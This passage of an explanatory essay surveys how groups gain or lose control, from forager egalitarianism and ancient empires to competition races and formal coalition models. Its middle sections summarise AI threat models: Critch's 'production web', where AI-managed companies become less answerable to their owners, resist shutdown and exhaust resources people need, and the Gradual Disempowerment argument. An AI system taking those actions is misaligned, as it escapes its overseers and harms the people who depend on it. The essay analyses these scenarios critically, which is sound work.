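If mockery fails, the group can go further. Teaching notes from SIUE, a university in Illinois, list the sanctions Boehm describes, from cool greetings and ridicule, through disobedience, ostracism and desertion, to expulsion and execution. After many of these sanctions, the offender can regain good standing. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Utku band in Arctic Canada, the band ostracized her for her displays of anger, but relations were almost cordial again by the time she left.

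Boehm's 1993 article, which the P2P Foundation excerpts, also gives examples of killings from several continents. In parts of Arnhem Land in Australia, Aboriginal people killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. A whole community can kill such a man fairly safely where nobody has bodyguards or a loyal police force. Killing him is riskier in societies with blood feuds, where his clan may retaliate unless it does the killing itself.

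Boehm's theory can work even if people are selfish. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated selfish individuals who wanted to dominate and resented being dominated. As their capacity for language grew, gossip let resentful individuals form coalitions against whoever was on top. At a certain point, a coalition of the entire population suddenly became dominant. The model assumed both the desire to dominate and the resentment.

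### How good the evidence is

Boehm began a survey of hundreds of societies in 1981, including tribes of farmers and herders as well as foragers. He looked for any source that described followers restraining leaders, and also for small societies in which individuals held substantial authority, so the sample was not random. Several hundred accounts of foragers contained only a few detailed descriptions of an obvious political crisis, perhaps because most anthropologists stay for a year or two and study something else. The survey therefore shows that people on several continents have restrained would-be rulers in this way, but not how often they tried and failed.

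The motives behind a killing are also hard to establish. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed people they took to be sorcerers, because the anthropologist who studied them did not think they were consciously singling out aggressive people.

The claims about prehistory are more doubtful. Boehm follows the anthropologist Bruce Knauft in thinking that humans were basically egalitarian until about 12,000 years ago. *Whither dominance?*, a review of dominance in primates and humans, points out that behaviour leaves few fossils and that researchers have increasingly criticized this view. Some of them argue that changing climates and habitats would have produced many kinds of society. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that foraging societies today tend to be more equal than farming ones, but that archaeologists have found signs of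 inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast of North America. Boehm accepts that a few settled foragers had hierarchies and claims equality only for nomadic ones.

Equality also often meant equality among men. When a visiting scientist asked the Ona of Tierra del Fuego about their chiefs, a man named Kankoat replied, "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." Boehm says that the group focuses mainly on men because they do most of the big-game hunting and almost all of the killing, and that it would treat a woman who sought power over the band the same way. But the coalition often does not interfere with control inside the household.

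Forager societies still involve control, which complicates their use as evidence on whether competition produces it. A coalition that can silence, expel or kill a member has control over that person, and Boehm says openly that the weak dominate the strong. Among foragers, a coalition of nearly everyone uses control to keep any single person from having it.

Still, the band differs from an empire because it controls its own members, mostly to stop them from bossing others around, and doesn't need to rule outsiders. This is policing, which might also help a group fight its neighbours more effectively. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* describes equality among the men of a group alongside cycles of revenge and terror between groups. Boehm's mechanism can explain why a band has no king, but it doesn't protect neighbouring bands.

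Size is another problem. The communities Boehm describes have a few dozen to a few hundred people, who can watch one another and gossip. For about the last five thousand years the main trend has been towards hierarchy, even though people presumably dislike being dominated as much as they ever did. Boehm sees modern democracies as a partial reversal, made possible by the threat of popular rebellion. But a democracy needs courts, elections and armed forces to do what a band does by talking, and somebody has to control these institutions.

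### Empires that offered good terms

Some defenders of the view cite even empires as evidence, arguing that the Persian and later the Roman empire grew because they were good at building coalitions. Both often let subject peoples keep their customs and gods, and may have offered better security than a small community could expect on its own. On this account, rulers who simply grabbed power would have provoked defensive coalitions, and more intelligent agents should detect such rulers earlier.

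This view has some merit. After Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BC, the Persians let Judeans deported by the Babylonians go home and rebuild their temple. Rome let many of its Italian allies run their own affairs as long as they supplied soldiers. Rulers who are tolerant in this way need fewer garrisons and face fewer revolts, which helps explain how empires got so large.

But an offer can look attractive because of what happens to those who refuse it. Suppose a city has an income of 10 when independent, and an empire demands 3 in tribute for protection worth 1. Accepting would leave the city with 8, so it should decline. If the empire destroys one in three cities that decline, however, independence is worth only about 6.7 on average, and the city should accept. A historian who saw only the terms and the peaceful submission might mistake this for a voluntary alliance.

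Both empires punished refusal severely. When the Greek city of Miletus led a revolt against Persia, the Persians captured it in 494 BC, and Herodotus reports that they killed most of the men and enslaved the women and children. In 149 BC Carthage handed over hostages and its weapons to avoid a war with Rome, but the Romans then ordered its people to abandon the city and move inland. They refused, and after a three-year siege the Romans burned Carthage and sold the survivors into slavery.

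Rome's Italian allies did better when they rebelled in 91 BC, after Rome had refused them citizenship. Within a year Rome was offering citizenship to allies who had stayed loyal or would lay down their arms. The allies had supplied a large part of the Roman army, so unlike the Carthaginians they still had weapons, and Rome could not easily do without their soldiers.

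## The view that competition can take control from everyone without any coalition aiming at it

On the third view, competition can make people lose control of their lives even though nobody sets out to take it from them. The competitors don't have to want control over outsiders or form a group at all, let alone one with goals of its own. Empires, by contrast, have rulers, and the alliances that resist them have members who agreed to fight.

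### A race to the bottom

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. His answer is "Moloch", an ancient god whose name Allen Ginsberg uses in a poem for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks. Alexander thinks that picturing the system as a person makes it easier to see how unlike a person it is.

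One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water, a farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that stops a farm's pollution and costs $300 a month to run. All the owners install one, and each earns $700.

An owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and turns it off. If *k* farms run without filters, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k*.

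| Farms without filters | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without a filter earns | Whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Turning off a filter saves the owner $300 and costs him $1 in dirtier water, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. Each of the other 999 farms also loses $1. Once more than 300 owners have turned their filters off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they each made when every filter was on. But any of them who turned the filter back on would lose another $299. Even if the owners foresee this, they can all end up turning their filters off and earning nothing.

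Steve then proposes a pact to use filters, and everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the others earn $699. Before long, other owners copy him. Those still in the pact can't easily punish the defectors, because an owner who polluted to get back at Mike would do just as much harm to each of the 998 other farms that had kept to the pact.

Alexander thinks that in many competitions, whenever competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value, some will do it, and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

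The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the site Nintil, disputes how often this happens. It argues that Alexander's examples work only if people are completely selfish, and that many of the problems would be solved if people were only 95 percent selfish. It adds that real companies rarely face competition so intense that they can pursue nothing but profit. According to the post, research has not found a race to the bottom in countries' pollution levels, although there is some evidence of one in labour regulation. The lake example therefore shows that sensible people can get trapped, but most groups have ways out that the fish farmers lack.

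### Processes that run on whoever is available

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch looks for the same pattern in an economy run largely by machines. He describes processes that tend to run their course no matter which participants carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times, but the group still gets to the restaurant.

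Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies start using AI software that recommends business decisions, and soon the software manages their staff directly. Companies that use less of it fall behind. The most automated ones, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. They replace their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

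Regulators struggle to follow what the companies are doing. It is also hard to bring a legal case against them, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

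Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries must relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, and Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company or AI system would not be enough to prevent that ending. But the endings match because Critch wrote them that way, so the stories illustrate what a robust process would be but don't show that the economy contains one.

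Critics of the story ask why the companies would stop serving their owners. If each company's AI system does what the shareholders want, it should spend money on keeping the air breathable, because the shareholders want breathable air. Defenders reply that the owners' instructions cause the problem. A company whose board reviews its AI system's decisions every week is slower than a rival whose board reviews them once a year. So the board tells the system to check in less often, even if it wishes all boards would slow down together. Each such step makes the company a little less responsive to what its owners want.

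The critics also doubt that caring about people is much of a handicap. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One reinvests all its profits and grows 10 percent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its profits on its owners' other wishes and grows 9 percent. After 50 years the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second, but the second has still grown to 74 times its original size without giving up what its owners care about. A small handicap is dangerous mainly if the larger company can take the smaller one's property, or if both need something in fixed supply, such as land. Defenders of the story expect the handicap to be much larger in the early years, when a company that waits for human decisions may lose most of its business.

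### When institutions need people less

Competition also protects many things people value. In a passage that Nintil quotes, Alexander imagines coffee growers who must keep their customers willing to buy and their workers willing to work. Because the growers need these people, the people have some protection, but the growers have no such reason to spare a rare bird's habitat if neither customers nor workers care about it.

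In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues ask what would happen to people if AI took over most of the roles in which others need them. They distinguish the influence people exert on institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, from the influence people have because institutions can't run without them. They think the second kind matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

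In the economy, this influence works through wages. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Companies need people's work, so they pay them, and people's spending gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI systems did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

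Culture has always depended on people to hold ideas and customs and pass them on. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Rome offered its Italian allies citizenship partly because it needed their troops. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which depend less on their citizens' taxes because they have income from sources such as oil. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give everyone else less attention. A state that collected most of its taxes from AI companies and used machines as police would need its citizens even less.

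These changes could also reinforce one another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, this would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably but have little say, and a harsher one, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of them.

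Rentier states are the closest thing we have to a test of this argument, but they don't settle it. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped create them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. We have no example of a country where all these needs disappeared at once.

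One objection to this argument is that a few owners of AI systems could end up in control, as in the first view, if they received most of the income and commanded the machines. Kulveit and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they expect competition to push owners, too, to hand decisions to AI systems, because the systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee closely.

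### Telling a process from a coalition

Some writers on AI distinguish domination, in which a narrow group takes over the ability to steer society, from competitive erosion, in which nobody has that ability any more. The difference affects what people can do about each danger.

Opponents can bargain with a coalition, split it by offering one member better terms, as Austria did when it allied with Zurich, or defeat it in a war. None of these methods would stop the pollution in the lake. If someone pays Steve $300 a month to run his filter, every other owner still gains $299 a month by turning his off. If Steve sells his farm, the buyer faces the same choice. No single party could agree to end the pollution. But a process can be easier to stop than a coalition, because nobody is devoted to keeping it going. If each owner were charged $300 a month for running without a filter, using one would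 leave him $1 a month better off, whatever the other owners did.

Blocking one route to control and seeing whether the system finds another doesn't reliably distinguish a coalition that seeks control from a process that has no such aim. Bern found another route when it turned from treaties to force, but a process can do the same. If a law required human managers, competing companies would automate their engineering instead. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps pushing a system back on course, and warns against treating it as an agent just because it behaves this way.

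A more informative test is whether anyone takes the new route at a loss. In a process, each participant takes it because they benefit, whereas in a coalition some members accept a loss for a shared aim and rely on the others to compensate them. For example, if one company kept a plant running at a loss for years because its rivals needed the plant to evade a regulation, and the rivals compensated it, that would be evidence of a coalition.

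Another sign is how participants react to a rule that binds them all. The fish farmers should welcome the charge, since it raises their earnings from nothing to $700. A coalition that profits from the existing arrangement should fight such a rule, and its members should share the cost of fighting it. Cutting off communication would also help distinguish the two cases, because farmers who never speak to one another will still pollute, while most coalitions would find it harder to act together. None of these signs is conclusive. Companies caught in a race may oppose a rule because they expect foreign rivals to ignore it, and coalition members can sometimes coordinate just by watching one another.

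Unplanned competition can also produce coalitions. In the fastest version of Critch's story, three automated organizations are covering the planet with factories. To avoid a conflict, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Nobody planned the race that led to this agreement, but people now face three organizations that have made a deal with each other.

### Would someone take charge?

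If a race makes everyone poorer, whoever stops it could make a lot of money, which is a reason to doubt that such races last. Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex compares the claim that science is broken to the claim that a $20 bill has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week without anyone picking it up. Similarly, if health care were as wasteful as people say, some entrepreneur should have opened a cheaper hospital and grown rich.

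Some competitors did organize. Nintil cites the payment companies PayPal and X.com, which merged in 2000 after a rivalry in which many PayPal employees worked 100 hours a week. It adds that people can see a problem coming and change course, which evolution can't do. Anyone who bought all the farms on the lake would run every filter and earn $700,000 a month.

But the last owner to sell could earn $999 a month by staying independent and polluting, so he has little reason to accept less. If all thousand owners held out for that much, the buyer would owe them $999,000 a month for farms that earn $700,000. A smaller pact would still be better than earning nothing. If 500 farms used filters, they would earn $200 each and the others would earn $500 each. The members would have to accept earning $300 less than their neighbours.

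One remedy is an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign. This protects each farmer from being the only one to pay for a filter, but not from someone like Mike, who waits for the rest to sign. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Soooo.... why doesn't someone build an app for this??* says that getting people to use such contracts looks like another coordination problem. Someone has to persuade people to sign, check that they comply and punish those who don't, while most of the benefits go to others.

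Races between countries are harder to stop, because no authority stands above all the competitors. Kulveit and colleagues add that the organizers we would normally turn to, such as governments and public opinion, face the same pressures. A government that slows automation may fall behind its rivals, and voters may have less influence by the time they want a treaty. People who would gain from organizing can therefore fail to do so if they are losing the means to act.

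Alexander also considers putting one person in charge of everything. In a passage that Nintil quotes, he argues that a monarch has already won every competition and so doesn't need to sacrifice anything to stay ahead. Real monarchs are less secure, since they depend on generals and officials who might replace them. A ruler with no rivals inside or outside the realm could end the competition, but would be a singleton, with the power to decide what everyone else does.

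## How far coalitions grow in formal models

Economists and political scientists have built models in which coalitions grow until one ruler has no rivals. In other models, several groups reach a lasting balance, or groups repeatedly grow and break up. The models differ mostly in what they assume about whether allies can trust one another, how far an army can reach, what happens to conquered land and how much people disagree about how to be governed.

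### Coalitions that nobody can safely split

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models people who can expel one another from power. Each person has a known amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can expel the rest permanently. Everyone wants above all to stay in, and then to have a larger share of their coalition's power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so two allies who expel a third person may later turn on each other.

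A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup can expel the rest and be self-enforcing itself. To check a coalition, one starts with its smallest subgroups. A person alone is always self-enforcing, but a pair is self-enforcing only if the two are exactly equal in power. Otherwise the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and can expel the other. One can then work out which groups of three are self-enforcing, then which groups of four, and so on.

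Suppose that A has power 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two of them hold more than half of the total power, so they can expel the third. But if A and B expel C, B can then expel A. A foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay together.

If we add D, with power 10, the total becomes 22. A, B and C together have 12, which is enough to expel D, and they do so because they know they will be safe from one another afterwards. None of them would side with D instead, because D is stronger than any two of them together and would end up ruling alone. The table lists other cases.

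| Powers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The three weakest expel the 10 |
| 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | The three weakest expel the 5 |
| 2, 3, 6, 10 | All four stay |
| 2, 2, 5 | The 5 rules alone |

The second and third rows show balancing, in which weaker parties join forces to stop the strongest. In the third row, the strongest person is barely ahead of the others but still loses everything, so a little less power would have been safer. The last row shows that balancing comes too late once one party has more than half of the power, because the rest can't stop it even if they all cooperate.

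The fourth row shows a less obvious way for balancing to fail. Together, the 2, the 3 and the 6 outweigh the 10 by 11 to 10. But if they expelled the 10, the 6 would outweigh the 2 and the 3 combined and rule alone. The 2 and the 3 are better off keeping the 10, whose presence protects them from the 6. For balancing to work, the weaker members must together outweigh the strongest and also be safe from one another once they have won.

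Requiring a larger share of power to expel someone can make the weak less safe. Suppose that expulsion in the first example takes more than two-thirds of the power instead of more than half. B and C together have 9 of the 12 units, enough to expel A. Neither could then expel the other, since even C's 5 units are less than two-thirds of 9. Under the old rule, B had a reason to protect A, because C could expel B once A was gone, but the new rule removes that danger to B.

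The model also gives a strong reason to doubt that coalitions grow steadily. If two separate self-enforcing coalitions merge, one almost certainly has more power and can expel the other without risk of being split afterwards. The merged coalition is therefore not self-enforcing. The same is true when a self-enforcing coalition admits a single newcomer, because one person alone counts as a self-enforcing coalition.

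Larger coalitions can still be stable, but only at certain sizes. If everyone has almost the same power, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on, each one double the last plus one. In a group of 100 such people, 63 would expel the other 37 and then stay together. A coalition of everyone is therefore possible if the group is one of these sizes, but it could not have grown one member at a time and been stable at every step.

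These results depend heavily on the assumption that promises aren't binding. If the same people met repeatedly, they could punish disloyalty later, as the two valleys could in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and larger groups might hold together. The model also leaves out any power that winners take from losers. If C took 7 of D's 10 units of power, C would have 12 out of 22 and could expel A and B, so balancing against one strong party could produce another.

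Real rulers worry about their own allies. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on dictators who face palace coups and the breakdown of their support coalitions, as well as protests and revolutions. These dangers help explain why dictators give loyalists jobs that call for competence. Holding a coalition together this way may protect a regime from its allies but weaken it against neighbouring states.

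### Axelrod's tribute model

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's players can think through every later betrayal. The actors in a simulation by Axelrod (1995), in *Building New Political Actors*, follow rules of thumb and remember who has been on their side. There are ten of them, arranged in a circle, and each starts with wealth between 300 and 500. A year in the model works like this:

1. **Demand.** Three actors, picked at random one after another, each get a chance to demand tribute from a neighbour. An actor looks for a target that is weaker than itself but has enough wealth to be worth robbing. If no target is weaker, it makes no demand.
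2. **Pay or fight.** The target can pay 250, or everything it has if it has less. If it fights, each side loses a quarter of the other side's wealth. The target chooses whichever costs it less.
3. **Commitment.** When one actor pays another, or when two fight on the same side, their commitment to each other rises by 10 percentage points. When they fight on opposite sides, it falls by 10.
4. **Harvest.** Every actor gains 20.

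Commitments draw other actors into fights. An actor next to a fight joins the side it is more committed to, and if that commitment is 30 percent, it contributes 30 percent of its wealth. It stays out if it is equally committed to both sides. An actor can also attack someone further away, but only if everyone in between joins the attack.

For example, if an actor with 400 fights one with 300, the stronger loses 75 and the weaker loses 100. They end up with 325 and 200, so the gap between them grows from 100 to 125. But fighting makes sense for most targets at first, because an attacker with 500 can do only 125 in damage, which is less than the tribute of 250. A lone attacker needs more than 1,000 before a target that can afford the full tribute would rather pay.

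In one run, the fifth actor attacked the fourth in year 9, and both lost wealth. A year later the fifth made another demand, and the weakened fourth actor paid. The payment partly committed the two to each other. In year 11 the fifth actor used this support to get tribute from the third, and in year 14 it fought the second in a small coalition with the two actors that had paid it tribute.

Axelrod ran the model five times for 1,000 simulated years each. Usually, neighbours first formed weak commitments, and then the actors divided into two clusters whose members were at least 50 percent committed to one another. In the second run, this had happened by year 50. Each fight strengthened commitments within a cluster and destroyed any commitments between the two clusters.

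Even so, the five histories were very different. One had four successful actors and no fights after year 200. Another had three, and its strongest actor collapsed after year 900. That actor had a slight commitment to a weaker one further round the circle and joined the weaker actor's war with only a tenth of its own forces. But fighting together increased its commitment, so it sent more forces to the next war and lost more. The wars destroyed over three-quarters of the population's wealth. Axelrod compares this collapse, which happened in only one of the five runs, to what the historian Paul Kennedy calls "imperial overstretch", in which great powers take on too many commitments.

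Starting out rich didn't help. Fourteen of the fifty actors had more than 10,000 in wealth at the end, and half of those had begun with less than average. Early wealth attracts stronger neighbours, and it can lead an actor to make demands that start costly fights.

Axelrod set three tests for whether a cluster had become a new political actor:

- It controls its members, who rarely rebel or conduct a foreign policy of their own.
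- It acts collectively, with the strong protecting the weak and everyone taking the same side against outsiders.
- Others recognize it as an actor.

The clusters did well on all three tests. No member fought the strongest member of its own cluster, though the rules allowed it. Weaker members did sometimes fight one another while the strongest stayed neutral. Members rarely had their own foreign policy, except when a weak one drew a strong one into a war. The third test was the easiest to pass, because every actor knows all the others' commitments and considers them when deciding whether to attack.

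A protection racket with a single boss could probably pass these tests too. The tests show that a cluster acts as a unit, but its behaviour might still follow entirely from what its strongest member wants. The model also doesn't explain where the desire for control comes from, since Axelrod gave every actor the habit of extorting its neighbours from the start. It does show how extortion can produce loyalty, which can then produce something like a state.

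In Axelrod's model, how far clusters of actors grow depends on geography. With ten actors in a circle, strong actors were still rising and falling after 10,000 simulated years, with large wars in between. When Axelrod let every actor reach every other, as navies allow, a single powerful actor tended to dominate because distance no longer protected the others.

### Why selection favours societies that can afford war

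In Axelrod's model, actors take wealth from one another but not land. In a chapter of Bisin and Federico's *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica describe models in which societies conquer land one piece at a time. The more land and "state power" a society has, the less likely it is to lose land. State power means the ability to win conflicts with a given amount of land.

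In Levine and Modica's model, losses also depend on luck. Each possible loss has a "resistance", *r*, and a chance of roughly *ε* to the power *r*, where *ε* is a small number that represents the importance of luck in war. If *ε* is 0.1, a loss with a resistance of 1 has a chance of about one in ten, and one with a resistance of 3 about one in a thousand. The weakest society has a resistance of zero, so its chance of losing land stays substantial however small *ε* gets.

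Victories make further victories easier, so sooner or later one society gets all the land. This is a hegemony, and it is hard to overturn because its challengers start with no land. When luck plays a small role and no outside power is strong enough to interfere, the region spends most of its time under hegemonies of the stable society with the most state power. One hegemony outlasts another by a factor that depends on the difference in their resistance to losing the first piece of land. If *ε* is 0.1 and one has 2 more units of resistance, the region spends about 100 times as long under it.

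But no hegemony lasts forever. Suppose rebels have a one in ten chance of taking a province, and the hegemon normally wins back a lost province but can't recover from losing three in a row. Rebels will take two provinces in a row about once in a hundred attempts and three in a row about once in a thousand. Most rebellions will therefore fail, and the one that finally succeeds will probably do so quickly, without major setbacks.

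Levine and Modica add that the strongest challengers may be "zealots", whose fanaticism wins wars but can't sustain a society for long. The zealots conquer the hegemon but soon lose its land. Many societies then fight over the land until one gets far enough ahead to take all of it.

Levine and Modica illustrate their model with the fall of China's Qing dynasty, which survived many rebellions, one of them fifteen years long, before revolutionaries overthrew it in less than a year in 1911. Some 35 years of warlords, civil war and Japanese occupation followed, and then the Communists took about three years to win the rest of the country. The sequence fits the model well, but one collapse can't show that hegemonies usually end this way, and they picked this one because historians know so much about it.

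The next question is what kind of society has the most state power. Thomas Malthus, who wrote on population around 1800, expected populations to grow until people had just enough to live on. In *Anti-Malthus* (2013), Levine and Modica argue that societies like this lose wars, because people on the edge of starvation can't stop farming to fight. What counts in war is a society's "free resources", the output left over once everyone has enough to survive. If a population of *π* produces *Y* and each person needs 1 to live, free resources are *Y* − *π*. Here is an invented example for a single piece of land:

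| People | Output | Output per person | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 50 |
| 100 | 180 | 1.80 | 80 |
| 200 | 250 | 1.25 | 50 |
| 250 | 250 | 1.00 | 0 |

Malthus would expect a population of 250. A ruler who wanted each person to be as rich as possible would choose 50. Conflict favours 100, because a population of that size can spare the most for war.

A society must also spend its surplus on war. Left to themselves, most families would buy jewellery rather than swords, since a single family's sword does almost nothing to protect the country. So the societies that last have customs or rulers that make people pay for swords. This selection doesn't make people better off, and it can even favour armies much larger than a country needs for its safety.

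### Why peaceful societies lose ground

Levine and Modica also compare societies that try to expand with societies that only defend what they have. Those that only defend never dominate in the long run, even if they defend themselves very well. For example, a defensive society with ten provinces and a 10 percent chance of losing one each decade would lose one every hundred years on average. Because it never takes any back, it would be gone in about a thousand years. An expansionist society that loses provinces just as often can replace them.

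Levine and Modica's model is the best formal argument for the last of the four steps, from having goals to seeking control of outsiders. Unlike the argument from instrumental convergence, it doesn't require anyone to understand why power is useful. Its conquerors can also rule the people they defeat, whereas the winners in Choi and Bowles's model replace them, which is that model's main weakness.

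But the argument has two gaps. First, expansion costs nothing in this version of the model, while a real empire has to pay for its garrisons and may provoke its neighbours into joining forces. Second, a peaceful society fails only because it won't retake what it has lost, so a society that fought to recover its own provinces but never took anyone else's might last. Levine and Modica's chapter also defines expansion so broadly that it includes missionary work and selling Coca-Cola, neither of which has to involve control.

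A later version of the model varies who decides to go to war. Each society has a commercial elite, which pays taxes, and a military elite, which receives them. In an "extractive" society the military elite decides and the tax is 1. In an "inclusive" society the commercial elite decides and the tax is lower, for example 0.3. A conqueror's military elite also collects a tax of 1 from the conquered land.

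For the military elite of an extractive society, conquest therefore raises income from 1 to 2. In an inclusive society, conquest would raise the military elite's income from 0.3 to 1.3, but the commercial elite decides whether to attack. The commercial elite pays 0.3 with or without an empire, so it gains nothing from conquest, and it has to bear the cost of the war. Two equally strong societies can thus differ in whether they seek control, because the group that decides on war receives the spoils in only one of them. An inclusive society may still attack occasionally, because the model includes random shocks that make war attractive for other reasons.

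### How outside powers prevent a hegemony

Levine and Modica's theory predicts more frequent hegemonies than Europe and India have had. They attribute the difference to outsiders, powers that can intervene in a region but are hard to invade, such as the Mongols in their deserts or the English behind the sea. Outsiders help the weaker side or take advantage of a hegemon that is busy elsewhere. If outsiders are strong enough, a hegemony is no more secure than any other arrangement.

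How the outsiders intervene also matters. Suppose two societies are fighting over a region, and outsiders help whichever side's share of the land falls below some threshold.

- If the threshold is very low, help comes too late and the stronger side wins.
- If it is somewhat higher, the outsiders stop the advance. The side that is ahead is still strong enough to hold its ground, so the fighting shrinks to border skirmishes, which Levine and Modica call a "hot peace".
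- If it is higher still, the side that gets help can counterattack. It may push the front back across the region until its opponent needs help in turn. This is a "prolonged war".
- If the two thresholds almost meet in the middle, the front has hardly any room to move, and there is a hot peace again.

More help for the weak can therefore make a war worse before it makes it better. Levine and Modica estimate that Syria's civil war, which they class as a prolonged war, killed about 380 people per 100,000 each year. The figure for Sri Lanka's, which they class as a hot peace, is about 20. But they assigned the wars to these classes themselves, so the comparison is more an illustration than a test.

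Outsiders in this theory help maintain a balance, as weaker neighbours do in the theory of balancing. Weaker neighbours have to worry about one another, as in the example above with the 2 and the 3, but an outsider protected by a sea or a desert has less to fear from the side it helps. The model takes this protection as given. A coalition that covered the whole world would have no outsiders, so Levine and Modica's reason for a lasting balance would disappear, leaving only their reasons for hegemony.

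### The best size for a country

In all of these models, size is mainly a source of strength. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, also consider its disadvantages. A large country can divide the cost of its government among more taxpayers, but it also has to satisfy people who want different things. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, points out that if the savings from size were all that mattered, a single world government would be most efficient. Diversity has benefits too, but people in the same country can eat different food much more easily than they can live under different laws.

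In the model, the world is a line of length 1 with people spread evenly along it. A person's position represents both where they live and what they want from a government. Suppose *N* countries of equal size divide the line, each with its government in the middle. Running a government costs *k*, whatever the country's size. Each person's welfare also falls by *a* times their distance from the government, so *a* measures how much a government that is far away or unlike them hurts them.

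Each country is 1/*N* long. Its people live between 0 and 1/(2*N*) from the government, so their average distance is 1/(4*N*). The total cost to the world is therefore

*Nk* + *a*/(4*N*)

The first term grows as the number of countries grows, and the second shrinks. One more country adds *k* to the total and saves about *a*/(4*N*²). The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

*N* = √(*a*/(4*k*))

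If *k* is 0.01 and *a* is 4, the best number is the square root of 100, or ten countries. Governments then cost 0.1 in total, and losses from distance add another 0.1. With five or twenty countries, the total would be 0.25 instead of 0.2. If *a* is only 0.04, the best number is one. So a single world state can have the lowest total even if nobody wants to rule the world, provided that people hardly mind how far they are from the government, as might be true of near-identical AI agents.

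Because of the square root, though, large changes in *a* have modest effects on the number of countries. To halve that number, *a* has to fall to a quarter of its value, and to get from ten countries to one it has to fall by 99 percent. A hundredfold increase in *k* would also reduce ten countries to one.

Alesina and Spolaore conclude that voters usually end up with more countries than is efficient, and that democratization leads to secessions. Everyone in a country pays the same tax, so people far from the government aren't compensated for their distance and have a reason to want a new border. Under the voting rules of a related paper, the number of countries is √(*a*/(2*k*)) when there is no threat of war. With *a* at 4 and *k* at 0.01, that is about fourteen countries, while the efficient number is ten.

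That paper, Alesina and Spolaore's *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (1996), adds the threat of war. People meet at random to divide resources worth *e* each. Two people from the same country always share equally. Two people from different countries end up in conflict with probability *p*, and then their shares depend on how much their countries spend on defence. The number of countries becomes

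*N* = √((*a* − *pe*)/(2*k*))

People prefer larger countries when conflict is more likely, because residents of a larger country meet fewer foreigners and divide the cost of defence among more taxpayers. The table keeps *a* at 4 and *k* at 0.01 and sets *e* at 4. The last column is the share of all meetings that end in international conflict, which is *p* times the chance of meeting a foreigner.

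| Chance of conflict with a foreigner (*p*) | Countries | Meetings that end in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.875 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.98 | 2 | 49% |
| 0.995 | 1 | 0% |

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, a very dangerous world has one country and no wars between countries. If the world becomes a little safer, that country breaks up and wars return. Alesina and Spolaore wrote soon after the end of the Cold War, and they suggested that this might explain why new countries and regional conflicts had multiplied just as the danger of war between the two blocs declined.

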